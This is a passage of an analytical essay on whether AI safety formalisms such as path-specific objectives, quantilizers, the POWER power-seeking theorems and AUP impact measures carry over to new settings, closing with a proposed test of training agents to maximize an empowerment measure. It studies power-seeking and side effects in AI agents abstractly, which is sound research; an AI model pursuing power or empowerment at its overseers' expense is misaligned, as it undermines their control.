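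Path-specific objectives reuse the path test from causal diagrams, but engineers also need the natural values of the delicate variables, which a graph doesn't contain. The quantilizer picture of limited optimization also applies to ordinary training, but the quantilizer cost bound depends on a cap on density ratios, which the KL penalty doesn't provide. POWER reuses the attainable values behind AUP, an impact measure, but its theorems are based on counting possible reward functions and don't account for which ones training favors.

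The POWER theorems don't follow from anything about AUP, so the view that the problems differ is right that some new mathematics was necessary. But researchers reused the central definitions in all three cases, which is hard to explain if the formalisms themselves come in two kinds. A defender of the view that only the purpose differs could correctly say that a theorem is equally true in both uses and that its premises merely fail in the new setting. However, whether the premises hold depends on the formalism and the system, not on anyone's purpose.

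The third view fits the cases best, but some of that fit is hindsight, because after any failure one can find something the formalism left out. A fairer test would be to predict a failure in advance. Song and colleagues' measure of empowerment ignores whether an effect is useful, and it has so far been used mainly to evaluate language-model agents. If the third view is right, training agents to maximize this measure should produce more clutter like the invalid tool calls in the customer-service benchmark. If the agents got better at their tasks without producing more clutter, that would count against the view.
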